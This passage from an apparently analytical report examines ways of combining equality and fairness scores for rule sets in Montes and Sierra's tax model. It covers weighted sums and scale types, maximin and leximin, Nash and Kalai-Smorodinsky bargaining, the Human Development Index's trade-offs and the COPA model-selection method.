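Their method also adds over norms as well as values, which neither Harsanyi's theorem nor additive value theory supports. Adding over norms assumes that each norm contributes the same amount whatever the other norms are. As Section 1 noted, this assumption fails in the tax model. Adding fines alone to the baseline changes nothing, because the authority never catches anyone. Adding detection alone also changes nothing, because a caught evader owes no tax and no fine. With both norms, evaders start losing money. Summing the norms' separate effects on fairness would give zero and leave out this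 joint effect.

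## How much of the result of a sum comes from its scales and weights?

Doubling every equality score changes a weighted sum in the same way as doubling the weight on equality, so a weight means nothing until we know the scale it multiplies. The claim that equality matters twice as much as fairness has to be made per point, and the size of a point depends on the scoring formula. Harsanyi's theorem, which Section 5 applied to values, shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't determine them.

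### What the numbers on a scale mean

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers means anything. If the equality scores 0.95, 0.74 and 0.71 are ordinal, we could replace them with 3, 2 and 1 and lose no information. On an interval scale, which economists call cardinal, we can also compare differences. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but on both scales, warming from 0°C to 20°C is twice as large a change as warming from 0°C to 10°C. A ratio scale also has a natural zero, so a plank that is twice as long as another in feet is also twice as long in metres.

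Although the equality score comes from an exact formula, it is only an ordinal measure of how well a society serves equality. Section 2 gave a second formula, based on the square root of the Gini index, that ranks all distributions of wealth in the same order but spaces them differently. To treat the score as more than ordinal, somebody would have to defend one spacing over the other.

Comparing scores on different values requires further knowledge. If units are comparable, we can say whether a gain in equality is larger than a gain in fairness. If levels are comparable, we can say whether a society is doing better on equality than on fairness. We can know either without the other, just as we might know that Ann got a bigger pay rise than Bob without knowing which of them earns more.

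### With ordinal scores, any Pareto-optimal option can win

If the designer trusts only the order of the scores on each value, any rescaling that keeps that order is as good as the original. On a finite menu, the designer can therefore give any Pareto-optimal option the highest total by choosing a suitable rescaling for each value.

1. On each value, give x a new score of 0.
2. Give the options that beat x on that value new scores between 0 and 1, in their original order.
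3. Give the options that do worse than x on that value new scores of -k or lower, again in their original order.
4. Take any rival whose original scores differ from x's. It doesn't dominate x, so it does worse on at least one value, which contributes -k or less to its total. The other k - 1 values contribute at most 1 each, so its total is at most -1. The total for x is 0, so x wins.

We apply the method to the maximin set, which came third of the four optimised sets when we added the published scores. The new scores, which we calculated ourselves, keep the published order on both values.

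| Rule set | Equality, rescaled | Fairness, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality set | 1 | -2 | -1 |
| Fairness set | -3 | 1 | -2 |
| Product set | -2 | 0.5 | -1.5 |
| Maximin set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | -4 | -3 | -7 |

No such rescaling can make a dominated option win, because the option that dominates it always has a higher total. The possible winners are therefore exactly the Pareto-optimal options, and adding ordinal scores does not narrow the choice further. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, makes the same point about a planner who wants the highest total well-being but knows only how each person ranks the options. The planner can be sure which of two options has the higher total only when the Pareto criterion already ranks them.

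Interval scales don't help by themselves if the designer ranks each pair of options using only those two options' scores. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) prove this in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Two options have just two scores on each value, and changing the unit and zero point can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. The sizes of differences matter only when there is a third score on the same value to compare them with, or when differences can be compared across values.

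### Which comparisons a sum, a maximin or a product needs

If two sets of numbers contain the same information, they should lead to the same ranking. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) used this principle to work out which ways of combining people's utilities suit each kind of information. The table applies the principle to values by showing what happens to three rankings when the scores change.

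| Change to the scores | Ranking by sum | Ranking by lowest score | Ranking by product, if all scores stay positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a separate constant for each value | Stays the same | Can change | Can change |
| Multiply by a separate positive number for each value | Can change | Can change | Stays the same |
| Apply one increasing formula to every score | Can change | Stays the same | Can change |

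Adding 0.2 to every equality score, for example, raises all the sums equally, so the sum's winner stays the same. But the product set now wins under maximin, because its lower score is 0.88 and the maximin set's is still 0.74. The seventh powers in Section 5 change the winner of the sum from the product set to the equality set, while the maximin set keeps the highest lower score (own arithmetic). A sum therefore requires scores in comparable units, whereas maximin requires their levels to be comparable.

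The theorems also show that these are nearly the only rules that fit the information. They assume that a rule can rank the options whatever their scores, compares two options using only those options' scores, respects Pareto and doesn't let one value always decide. According to Roberts's summary, if only units are comparable, the rule must be a weighted sum, except in how it ranks options with equal totals. If only levels are comparable and the rule treats all values alike, it must follow the score at one position in the order, such as the lowest or the highest. If the rule must also give values with lower scores at least as much weight as those with higher ones, the result is maximin.

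A product needs a meaningful zero for each value but no common unit. Doubling all the equality scores doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged, but moving the zero can change it. If we subtract 0.60 from every equality score, the maximin set's product (0.104) overtakes the product set's (0.097) (own arithmetic). Sharing a zero across values doesn't help if that zero is arbitrary. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, when scores can be any number, a shared but movable zero with separate units is no better than having no comparability. One can shift every scale by the same amount and then stretch each one differently, which leaves the old zeros in different places.

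A score of 0 in the tax model has no obvious meaning. Montes and Sierra call it neutral, but rules that ignored whether people evade tax would give a fairness score of about -0.6, as the baseline does.

Comparing both units and levels permits more rules, but Roberts points out that these are still restrictive. Suppose scores of (0.5, 0.5) are as good as (0.4, 0.7). Doubling the distance from (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.3, 0.9), which must also be equally good (own arithmetic). These rules therefore can't represent a designer who minds small imbalances between values a little and large ones much more. Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem for three or more people that leaves little besides the sum and a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-lowest score. One of its conditions is that people who are equally well off under both options don't affect the comparison. The same condition,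 applied to values, failed in Section 5's example of the courts, where the accuracy of hearings affected how much access to them was worth. The theorem therefore doesn't force a designer who accepts that example to choose between adding and maximin.

Knowing which gains are larger may still not be enough to add them when there are three or more values. Suppose a reform improves equality but harms fairness and thrift, and the designer judges the gain larger than either loss. The two losses together might be larger or smaller than the gain. Roberts shows that a rule which uses only the order of such gains and losses, and only those between the two options at hand, has to add up two people's utilities with equal weights and ignore everyone else's. Comparisons with other options can supply the missing information about size. For instance, if a further loss of fairness would be as large as the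 loss of thrift, the designer can compare the total loss of fairness with the gain in equality.

These theorems don't show that a designer who can't yet compare levels should ignore balance between values, because they treat missing information as if it didn't exist. Roberts separates meaningless comparisons from meaningful ones that are unavailable, and only meaninglessness gives a principled reason to exclude a rule. When a comparison is meaningful but unavailable, the designer can look for the information or estimate it.

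### Why a range from -1 to 1 does not settle the exchange rate

Montes and Sierra give every value measure a range from -1 to 1 because, they explain, it would be hard to tell which value a rule set pursues more aggressively if the scores had no limits. The common range makes the scores easier to read, but it doesn't make a point of equality worth as much as a point of fairness.

A score near -1 means very different things on the two scales. Equality is close to -1 when one person owns nearly everything, which is far from anything in the published results. Fairness is -1 whenever no evader is in the poorest group, which would happen by chance in about one in ten runs under the baseline (own arithmetic).

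Equal weights therefore imply a definite and debatable exchange rate. Putting one more of the ten evaders in the poorest group raises fairness by 0.2, which is as much as equality rises when the Gini index falls by 0.10. With equal weights, eliminating all of the society's initial inequality, a Gini index of 0.33, is worth as much as putting 3.3 more evaders in the poorest group. With 20 evaders instead of ten, each would count half as much, because the formula uses the share of evaders (own arithmetic). The instruction to "weigh the values equally" doesn't justify these rates, though some people may think they are good ones.

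As Section 5 noted, the argument for weighing people's interests equally doesn't carry over to values, so it doesn't support equal weights for values, which people often defend as the neutral choice when nobody can agree on others. Even a designer who wanted to treat equality and fairness equally would first have to decide whether this meant giving equal weight to each point, to the best available improvement in each value, or to something else.

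### How far the weights can move before the winner changes

The designer may not need an exact rate, because the same rule set can win over a wide range of rates. If one point of equality is worth w points of fairness, the total is w × equality + fairness. Two rule sets tie when w equals the difference in their fairness divided by the difference in their equality. For the fairness and product sets, this is 0.45, the rate from Section 3. The table, calculated for this report from the published scores, shows the winner for every positive w.

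| Weight on equality relative to fairness (w) | Winner | Fall in the Gini index worth as much as one more evader in the poorest group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Fairness set | More than 0.22 |
| 0.45 to 4.67 | Product set | 0.0214 to 0.22 |
| 4.67 to 4.86 | Maximin set | 0.0206 to 0.0214 |
| Above 4.86 | Equality set | Less than 0.0206 |

The product set scores best over a more than tenfold range of weights. To prefer the fairness set, a person would have to accept a rise of more than 0.22 in the Gini index, two thirds of the society's initial inequality, in exchange for putting one more evader in the poorest group. People can use the last column to debate that trade-off directly, without asking how important fairness is in general.

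The limits in the table are less certain than they look, because rounding of the published scores alone could raise the lower one to 0.6 or reduce the upper one to 3.25. If equality is measured with the square-root formula instead, and variation between runs is ignored, the product set wins when w is between about 0.38 and 2.6 (own arithmetic). The product set therefore wins with equal weights on either measure, but a designer with a weight of 4 would choose it under the original formula and the equality set under the square-root formula.

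An approximate comparison can be enough to use these results. In an example of Amartya Sen's that Roberts quotes, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even though we can't compare their well-being exactly. Likewise, a designer who thinks a point of equality and a point of fairness are worth the same, to within a factor of two, can choose the product set without a more precise comparison.

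If advisers propose different rates, the designer also has to decide how to merge them. Suppose one adviser sets w at 1 and another at 4. The ordinary average is 2.5 points of fairness per point of equality. But if the advisers state the same rates as points of equality per point of fairness, the rates are 1 and 0.25 and their average is 0.625, equivalent to a w of 1.6. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, gives a w of 2 either way (own arithmetic). Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, reaches a related result about merging conflicting comparisons of people's well-being. Under mild conditions, the method has to be a kind of product if the comparisons have ratio scales. If they cover only levels and differences, one set of comparisons has to prevail over all the others.

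### Letting the menu set the scale

When nobody can supply an exchange rate between the values, analysts often derive one from the available options. A common method gives the worst available score on each value a 0 and the best a 1, spaces the others proportionally and adds the results. This is equivalent to setting w to the range of fairness scores divided by the range of equality scores, so w depends on which options are available. The arithmetic throughout is my own.

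| Scores used | Implied w | Product set | Maximin set | Fairness set | Equality set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1 | 1.59 | 1.48 | 1.53 | 0.67 |
| Rescaled over the four optimised sets | 3.46 | 1.27 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rescaled over those four and the baseline | 2.49 | 1.57 | 1.53 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| Rescaled over the four without the equality set | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not on the menu |

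With the published scores, the fairness set beats the maximin set. After rescaling over the four optimised sets, the maximin set beats the fairness set by 1.24 to 1.00. If the equality set is then removed, the two tie, although neither has changed. The product set comes first every time because all four values of w fall within its range.

Economists call this method relative utilitarianism when the scores are people's utilities. It gives the same weight to each person's move from their worst available option to their best. This has some appeal as a way to give people equal influence, but it can be absurd when applied to values. If every available tax code had nearly the same equality score, the method would give the tiny difference between the most and least equal codes as much weight as a huge difference in fairness.

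Swing weighting, a technique from decision analysis, also uses the range of scores but asks people how much each range matters. The designer imagines a rule set with the worst available score on both values, (0.60, -0.28), and asks whether it would be better to raise equality to 0.95 or fairness to 0.93. The better improvement gets 100 points, and the other gets points in proportion to its importance.

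Suppose someone rates the importance of the improvement in fairness at 100 and the improvement in equality at 50. Fairness rises by 1.21, so each point is worth about 83, while equality rises by only 0.35, so each point is worth about 143. That makes w about 1.7, so the weight on equality must be higher even though this person considers the improvement in fairness twice as important. If they had entered weights of 2 for fairness and 1 for equality, w would be 0.5, less than a third of the value their ratings imply. Over this menu's range, the product set wins as long as the improvement in equality is between 13% and 135% as important as the improvement in fairness (own arithmetic).

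Swing weighting still requires a judgement about the exchange rate, but it puts that judgement in terms people can understand. It assumes that they can answer consistently and that each point of a value is worth the same throughout its range. The designer also has to ask again whenever the menu changes. If the equality set is removed, the person in the example should give 100 points to the improvement in equality, now from 0.60 to 0.74, and 78 to the improvement in fairness, from 0.74 to 0.93. This keeps w at 1.7, so the change in the menu doesn't reorder the remaining options.

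COPA, a method for choosing among trained machine learning models, replaces each score with the share of the other options that do better. Javaloy, Vergari and Valera (2025) argue in *COPA* that measures with different meanings are not comparable just because they share a range. Accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, another measure of how well a classifier performs, both run from 0 to 1, but equal gains on the two aren't equivalent. After COPA converts the scores to ranks, every measure has the same spread, and being in the top quarter means the same thing on each. The method then weights the ranks and combines them using a formula with an adjustable setting, p. With p = 1, it adds the weighted ranks. As p increases, the worst weighted rank counts for more, and at p = infinity it is the only one that counts.

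COPA, a method for choosing among models, was tested on 2,148 language models from a public leaderboard, using six performance tests and the carbon dioxide emissions from running each model. Of these, 487 were Pareto-optimal, far too many to inspect by hand. COPA was then compared with other ways of choosing a model, all giving equal weight to average performance and emissions. Adding the raw scores selected a model in the top 1% for performance, but its emissions were higher than those of about 87% of the models. Dividing each measure by its maximum before adding selected GPT-2, which had almost the lowest emissions but was in the bottom 10% for performance. COPA selected a model in roughly the top 18% on both. Equal weights had different effects because each method scaled the measures differently.

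This doesn't show that COPA found the right exchange rate. Converting scores to ranks assumes that passing the same number of rivals is worth the same on every measure. A negligible improvement can move an option past dozens of rivals where scores are close, while a large improvement might move it past none where scores are far apart. Javaloy and colleagues acknowledge that ranks discard the sizes of differences, and they advise users to check the original scores before deciding. The method also assumes that the options are independent samples from one population, which is more reasonable for thousands of models than for a few tax codes designed as alternatives.

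In the tax model, the four optimised sets rank in reverse order on equality and fairness, so with equal weights and p = 1 all four tie. With p = infinity, only the product and maximin sets tie for first place. Adding a rule set at (0.72, 0.70), which the maximin set dominates, would break this tie in favour of the maximin set, while adding one at (0.70, 0.80), which the product set dominates, would break it in favour of the product set (own arithmetic). On a small menu, someone could therefore decide the result by proposing a rule set that nobody wants. In a population of thousands, one extra option makes almost no difference.

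One of COPA's demonstrations is less convincing. It compares methods of training image classifiers by their accuracy on four sets of unfamiliar images. One method, Mixup, ranked below two others on average accuracy but above them under COPA. The paper's explanation is that accuracy varied more on some sets, so those sets had more influence on the average. But accuracy is already in the same unit on every set, the share of images classified correctly. If the user cares about the number of mistakes and each set matters equally, a set where the methods differ more should have more influence.

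### Options that no weighting selects

A weighted sum may never select a particular Pareto-optimal option, whatever the weights. As Section 4 showed, the maximin set only just avoids this. If its fairness were 0.73 instead of 0.74, no weight would make the sum select it, although it would still be Pareto-optimal (own arithmetic).

On a diagram with equality on the horizontal axis and fairness on the vertical axis, a straight line between the product set and the equality set passes through a fairness of 0.735 at an equality of 0.74. The altered maximin set lies just below that point. A weighted total changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so no point on the line has a higher total than the better of its two ends. With positive weights, a point directly below the line has a lower total than the point above it. So for any positive weights, either the product set or the equality set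 has a higher total than the altered maximin set.

The published scores are too imprecise to show whether the real maximin set is above the line. Its margin is 0.005, which could come from rounding alone. If the ten evaders' outcomes were independent, an average over 500 runs would have a standard error of about 0.01, twice the margin (own arithmetic).

Missing such an option can be correct, because one of the two ends is better for somebody who would always trade one score for the other at the same rate. But a designer might reasonably want both scores to be above 0.72, and only the altered maximin set, of the four, meets that standard. The designer would never find it by trying every possible pair of weights and listing the winners. Javaloy and colleagues note that weighted sums have this limit in general, and that choosing the option whose worst weighted score is best can reach any Pareto-optimal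 option. They add that this method can also select options that are only weakly Pareto-optimal.

### Drawing lots between rule sets

The designer could also reach a point on the line by drawing lots. If the product set has a 7/8 chance of becoming law and the equality set 1/8, the average scores are:

equality = 7/8 × 0.71 + 1/8 × 0.95 = 0.74

fairness = 7/8 × 0.88 + 1/8 × (-0.28) = 0.735

This lottery dominates the altered maximin set, which has the same equality but a fairness of only 0.73. The altered maximin set is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal if the menu includes all lotteries over a finite number of rule sets. On that larger menu, an option is Pareto-optimal exactly when it has the highest total, alone or tied, under some positive weights.

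The lottery fits the tax model's definitions, because an alignment score is already an average over runs that differ by chance, and the lottery adds one more source of chance. But the society would live under one of the two rule sets, not a compromise between them, with a one-in-eight chance that most evaders would escape the poorest group. By comparison, the altered maximin set would put an average of 8.65 of the ten evaders in the poorest group (own arithmetic). Someone who cares about more than the average score on each value, like the designer in Section 5 who preferred both values to succeed together, could reject the lottery for this reason.

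Using both rule sets at once wouldn't produce the same averages. If seven eighths of the country lived under the product set and the rest under the equality set, the national Gini index would also depend on differences in wealth between the two regions, and the poorest fifth of the nation might come mostly from one of them. Alternating between the rule sets has a similar problem, since each would start with the distribution of wealth the other had left.

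A designer who ranks options by a weighted sum will never rank a lottery between two options above both of them, because the lottery's total lies between theirs or equals both. Drawing lots might still be a fair way to settle a tie between people who want different rule sets, but the reason for doing so would have to come from outside the sum.

### The exchange rate inside the Human Development Index

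The United Nations Development Programme ranks countries each year by the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person. The programme rescales each component between a minimum and a maximum. For income it uses the logarithm, so an extra dollar counts for less in richer countries. In 2010 it switched from the arithmetic mean of the three rescaled scores to the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, so that a high score on one component could no longer fully make up for a low score on another.

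The change also altered what an extra year of life was worth. Under the old formula, with life expectancy running from 25 to 85 years and income from $100 to $40,000, one extra year added as much to the index as a rise of about 10% in income, whatever the country. Under the new formula, its value in dollars of annual income per person is approximately:

income × ln(income/163) / (life expectancy - 20)

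Here $163 and 20 years are the 2010 edition's minimums. Zimbabwe then had an income of $176 per person and a life expectancy of 47, so an extra year of life counted the same as 50 cents of annual income under the new formula, compared with about $18 under the old one. For a country with an income of $50,000 per person and a life expectancy of 80, an extra year counts the same as about $4,800 under the new formula (own arithmetic).

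The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, criticised these trade-offs. He said most users of the index probably wouldn't realise how little weight it now gave to longevity in poor countries. A little economic growth could improve a poor country's score even if its health system collapsed and life expectancy fell. He also thought the index valued extra schooling far too highly compared with its economic returns. He thought another formula could have avoided much of this while still limiting how far one component could make up for another, and that the Programme should state the trade-offs openly.

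A government that wants a higher ranking faces the same trade-offs even if the index is meant to measure development and not to put a price on life. The geometric mean gives a figure as low as 50 cents partly because of where the minimum income was set. Zimbabwe's income was so close to that minimum that its rescaled income score was almost zero, and when the scores are multiplied together, a small increase in a score near zero has a very large effect. With a minimum of $100 instead of $163, an extra year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth about $3.70, more than seven times as much (own arithmetic). The maximums have no effect on the ranking under the new formula, because changing one multiplies every country's index by the same number.

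## Should the worst-served value, or balance between values, decide?

The geometric mean in the Human Development Index limits how far a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. Maximin allows no such compensation, because the designer compares rule sets only by their lowest alignment scores and chooses the one whose lowest score is highest.

In the tax model, the lowest scores are 0.74 for the maximin set, 0.71 for the product set, 0.60 for the fairness set, -0.28 for the equality set and -0.59 for the baseline. Even if the product set had a perfect fairness score, the maximin set would still rank first by this measure, because the product set's equality score would still be 0.71.

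Maximin ignores the higher score, so it can leave a tie between a rule set and one that dominates it. Suppose the menu also held a rule set scoring 0.74 on equality and 0.80 on fairness. It dominates the maximin set, but both have a lowest score of 0.74, so maximin allows either. Leximin (short for lexical maximin) breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest scores, and so on until the options differ. Here it would choose the added set. A leximin winner is always Pareto-optimal, because if one option dominates another and we list each option's scores from lowest to highest, the dominating option's score is at least as high at every place in the list and higher in at least one.

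### The search for the most compatible rules

Montes and Sierra derive maximin from a definition of compatibility. They call two values compatible to degree d under a rule set if both alignment scores are at least d. The highest possible d is the lower of the two scores, so the rule set under which the values are most compatible is the maximin choice. Their search found a rule set that scores 0.74 on both values, although the target did not require equal scores. A good search tends to end with equal scores because, whenever giving up a little of the higher score would raise the lower one, the search has not yet reached the maximin choice.

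The search averages each value over 500 runs and then takes the lower average. Montes and Sierra point out that taking the lower measure in each run and then averaging would be a different target. The two reforms in Section 5 show the difference. Both score 0.4 on the first target. On the second, the reform under which both values succeed or fail together still scores 0.4, but the one under which only one value succeeds scores 0. A designer who worries that one value will fail in the society that actually results should therefore use the second target, but the maximin set is based on the first.

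Montes and Sierra claim weak Pareto optimality for the maximin choice (Section 1). Any rule set whose lowest score really is the highest available has this property, since an alternative that was better on every value would have a higher lowest score. But many other rule sets have it too, including the equality, fairness and product sets on the menu of five, even though the equality set scores -0.28 on fairness. Weak Pareto optimality therefore doesn't single out the maximin choice or provide a reason to make it.

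A designer also cannot use Pareto optimality to check whether the search has succeeded. If the search had returned the product set, none of the other four sets would have beaten it on both values, but the search would still have missed its target because the maximin set's lowest score is higher.

Montes and Sierra concede that the maximin set may not seem much better than the product set. The maximin set lowers the average Gini index by 0.015, and on average 0.7 fewer evaders end up in the poorest group (own calculation). Preferring it on the basis of these differences requires an argument for giving priority to the lowest score.

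### Why the worst-off person might come first

The best-known arguments for maximin are about people. John Rawls proposed the difference principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). *Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle* summarises it as the principle that social and economic inequalities should improve, and ideally maximise, the life situation of the least advantaged group. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would be in it. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible, since any of them might end up there. Harsanyi, who used a similar thought experiment to defend adding, objected that a rational chooser would maximise expected utility instead.

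In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond proposed an equity condition for cases where two people disagree about two options and everybody else is indifferent. If one person is worse off than the other under both options, the condition says that the worse-off person should get their way, however small their gain and however large the other's loss. d'Aspremont and Gevers, who call this "extremist equity", use an argument of Hammond's to show that it leads to leximin if the ranking also respects Pareto, treats people as interchangeable and compares two options using only the utilities in those two.

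When applied to two values instead of people, the equity condition is almost the same as the conclusion. If one rule set has a higher minimum score and the other a higher maximum, the condition ranks the first above the second. Otherwise, one rule set's minimum and maximum are both at least as high as the other's, and the Pareto criterion ranks them.

With more values, the condition has consequences that are easier to miss. Start with three scores of 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90.

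1. Raise the lowest score to 0.11 and cut the second to 0.20. The condition counts this as an improvement, because only two values are in conflict and the worse-served one gains.
2. Raise the lowest score again, to 0.12, and cut the third to 0.20. This is an improvement for the same reason.

So (0.12, 0.20, 0.20) ranks above (0.10, 0.90, 0.90), and a gain of 0.02 outweighs two losses of 0.70. With a hundred values, the designer could split the gain into 99 smaller steps and cut a different one of the other scores at each step. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proves in general that, under similar conditions, a ranking that follows leximin whenever only two people are affected must follow it however many are affected.

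Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, reject such absolute priority as implausible. They also reject simple adding, which gives the worst off no priority. Prioritarianism, the usual compromise, gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, but enough trivial benefits to the best-off people can still outweigh a significant benefit to the worst-off person. They would like a ranking that meets two modest demands:

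- For any gain to a worst-off person, some loss is small enough that imposing it on each of the best-off people is worthwhile, however many of them there are.
- A small enough loss to one person is worth accepting if everyone else gains enough.

They show that no ranking can do both and also meet three standard conditions. One condition is that copying every person the same number of times never changes which option is better.

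That condition matters less for values, because populations grow but a designer has no reason to copy every value on the list. If the condition is dropped, a formula from Fleurbaey and colleagues meets the others. It gives the best-off position a weight of 1, the next 2, the next 4 and so on. For two values, this means doubling the lower score and adding the higher. The product set then scores 2.30, the maximin set 2.22, the fairness set 2.13 and the equality set 0.39. The maximin set overtakes the product set only if the lower score counts more than 4.67 times as much as the higher (own arithmetic). A designer can therefore give the worse-served value considerable priority and still choose the product set.

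### Which arguments survive the move to values?

Rawls's original argument fails for values for the same reason that Harsanyi's thought experiment did in Section 5. The closest substitute is to imagine a designer who doesn't know which of the two values matters and wants to be safe either way. Harsanyi's objection still applies to this version. If the designer thinks fairness is three times as likely as the other value to be the one that matters, giving it three times the weight seems more reasonable than acting as if the worst case were certain.

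The idea that it is wrong to sacrifice one person for others doesn't apply to values either. Someone left at the bottom of society can complain that other people's gains don't make their own life better. But a low score doesn't harm a value, as noted in Section 3, and the same people live with the results for both values.

Applying maximin to values can also hurt the worst-off people, whom Rawls wanted to protect. The maximin set gives the poorest group 3% of the common fund, while the equality set gives it 20% and leaves everyone with nearly the same wealth. The poorest people are probably better off under the equality set, even though it ranks last of the four under maximin. A follower of Rawls should apply maximin to people's prospects rather than to a list of values that includes equality.

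The requirement to treat people as interchangeable is plausible because the result seems no better or worse if Ann and Bob swap places, but it also fails when applied to values. If equality and fairness swap scores, the equality set's (0.95, -0.28) becomes (-0.28, 0.95). The average Gini index rises from 0.025 to 0.64, almost twice the society's initial level, and 9.75 of the ten evaders end in the poorest group instead of 3.6 (own arithmetic). Few people would be indifferent between those two societies. Leximin ranks them as equally good because it assumes that equal scores on the two scales mean the values are equally well served, which Section 6 gave reasons to doubt.

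In Mongin's *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019), Hammond gives an example that seems to support his condition. A few euros are worth less to a rich person who would spend them on a better bottle of wine than to a poor mother who could buy medicine to save her child's life. The example is persuasive, and something similar may be true of values, since the first improvements to a badly served value may matter most. But it supports giving extra weight to low scores, not unlimited weight. Hammond now sides with Harsanyi against Rawls on how to choose behind the veil, though he uses a different concept of utility.

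The best remaining argument is that some values may be indispensable. Perhaps no one is obliged to obey a tax code under which evaders regularly become the richest people, however much equality it produces. This argument doesn't depend on treating fairness as a person. It's a good reason to reject the equality set, but it can't decide between the maximin and product sets, because neither comes close to abandoning a value.

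Maximin has one practical advantage. If a designer lists equality twice under slightly different names, a sum with equal weights counts it twice, while the lowest score barely changes. Its drawback is that a value every option serves badly can decide the outcome by itself. For example, if all the rule sets scored between -0.50 and -0.40 on privacy, and fairness never fell below -0.30, privacy alone would determine the winner.

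### Multiplying gains over a reference point

The mathematician John Nash found a way to balance two people's interests without a common unit. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can both gain by cooperating but have several ways to do it. He sets each person's utility at 0 if they fail to agree, and leaves the units arbitrary. He then assumes:

- They never settle on a bargain if another would be better for both.
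- If they would choose a certain bargain from a large menu, they also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it.
- If the menu treats the two symmetrically, they get equal utility.

Nash also assumes that they can draw lots between bargains. He proves that they must then choose the bargain with the highest product of gains. The argument goes as follows:

1. Choose the units so that this bargain gives each person a gain of 1.
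2. No available bargain has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small chance, and the first bargain the rest, would have a product above 1.
3. The whole menu therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical menu on which no gains add up to more than 2. On that larger menu, the only symmetrical bargain that nothing beats for both people is (1, 1).
4. So they would choose (1, 1) from the larger menu and, by the second assumption, from the original one.

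In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter household objects. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher sum but a product of only 56. Changing the units of one person's utility can change which trade has the higher sum, but not which has the higher product (see Section 6). For example, if all of Jack's utilities were multiplied by ten, the sum would be higher when Bill gives up the ball (62) than when he keeps it (54) (own arithmetic).

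Applying this to the tax model means taking the baseline as the reference and multiplying each rule set's gain in equality by its gain in fairness. All the figures in the table are this report's own calculations from the published scores.

| Rule set | Gain in equality | Gain in fairness | Product of gains | Product if the equality reference is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality set | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
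| Fairness set | 0.26 | 1.52 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Product set | 0.37 | 1.47 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Maximin set | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

When gains are measured from the baseline, the product set narrowly wins, and it would still win if lotteries between the rule sets were also options. Its gain in equality is 7.5% smaller than the maximin set's, and its gain in fairness is 10.5% larger. But rounding in the published equality scores alone could reverse its lead.

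In the last column, the equality reference rises from the baseline's 0.34 to 0.60, and the maximin set wins. The switch happens at about 0.425, and above about 0.68 the equality set wins (own arithmetic). As the reference rises, the gains in equality measured from it get smaller, so each extra point adds proportionally more to the product. Starting from the product set, one more point of equality is worth about 4 points of fairness with the first reference and about 13 with the second. The designer therefore sets an exchange rate between the values by choosing the reference.

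For Bill and Jack, the reference point is what each keeps if they make no deal, but values have no such fallback. Nash also explains his symmetry assumption as equal bargaining skill, which values don't have either. Montes and Sierra introduced the baseline to measure what each norm contributes, and they did not suggest that equality should be guaranteed 0.34 or fairness -0.59. A society whose current tax code had an equality of 0.60 might prefer to count gains from there. Someone who thought that code unjust could reasonably object that it shouldn't influence what replaces it.

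### Equal shares of the possible gain

The designer can consider how much each value could gain, as well as the reference. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces Nash's axioms with a different set of four that also lead to a single solution. That solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain over the reference, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

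In the tax model, the largest possible gains over the baseline are 0.61 for equality and 1.52 for fairness. The product set achieves 61% of the equality gain and 97% of the fairness gain, while the maximin set achieves 66% and 88%. A designer who wants the lower of the two shares to be as high as possible would choose the maximin set. A lottery with a 78% chance of the maximin set and a 22% chance of the equality set would equalise the shares, with each value achieving 73% of its possible gain on average (own arithmetic).

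This method doesn't depend on units either, but its result can depend on options that nobody chooses. If the designer may not use lotteries and the equality set is no longer available, the largest possible gain in equality falls to 0.40. The maximin set then achieves 100% and 88% of the largest possible gains, and the product set 93% and 97%, so the product set wins (own arithmetic). Nash's second assumption rules out this kind of reversal.

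The Nash product has a different oddity, which is that making one rule set fairer can lower the fairness of the set chosen. Suppose an improvement raises the maximin set's fairness from 0.74 to 0.78. Its product of gains rises to 0.548, just above the product set's 0.544, so the designer switches to it and the chosen fairness falls from 0.88 to 0.78. With equal shares and no lotteries, the designer would have chosen the maximin set both before and after, so the chosen fairness would have risen (own arithmetic). A person whose prospects had improved would have a real grievance if they ended up with less, but with values, the switch may mean only that a better compromise has become available.

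### When multiplying scores goes wrong

Montes and Sierra multiply the equality and fairness measures themselves instead of gains over the baseline. If both are negative, they put a minus sign in front of the product, so that two failures don't count as a success. If only one is negative, they leave the product as it is.

In that last case, the formula can rank a rule set above one that dominates it. Suppose one rule set always scores 0.50 on equality and -0.28 on fairness, and another always scores 0.95 and -0.28. The second dominates the first, but their products are -0.14 and -0.27, so the formula ranks the first higher (own arithmetic). This happens because raising equality lowers the product when fairness is negative.

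Montes and Sierra's published results show the flaw. The equality set dominates the baseline, which has no taxes, because it improves both values. Yet they report a combined score of -0.26 for the equality set and -0.22 for the baseline, so their formula ranks the baseline higher.

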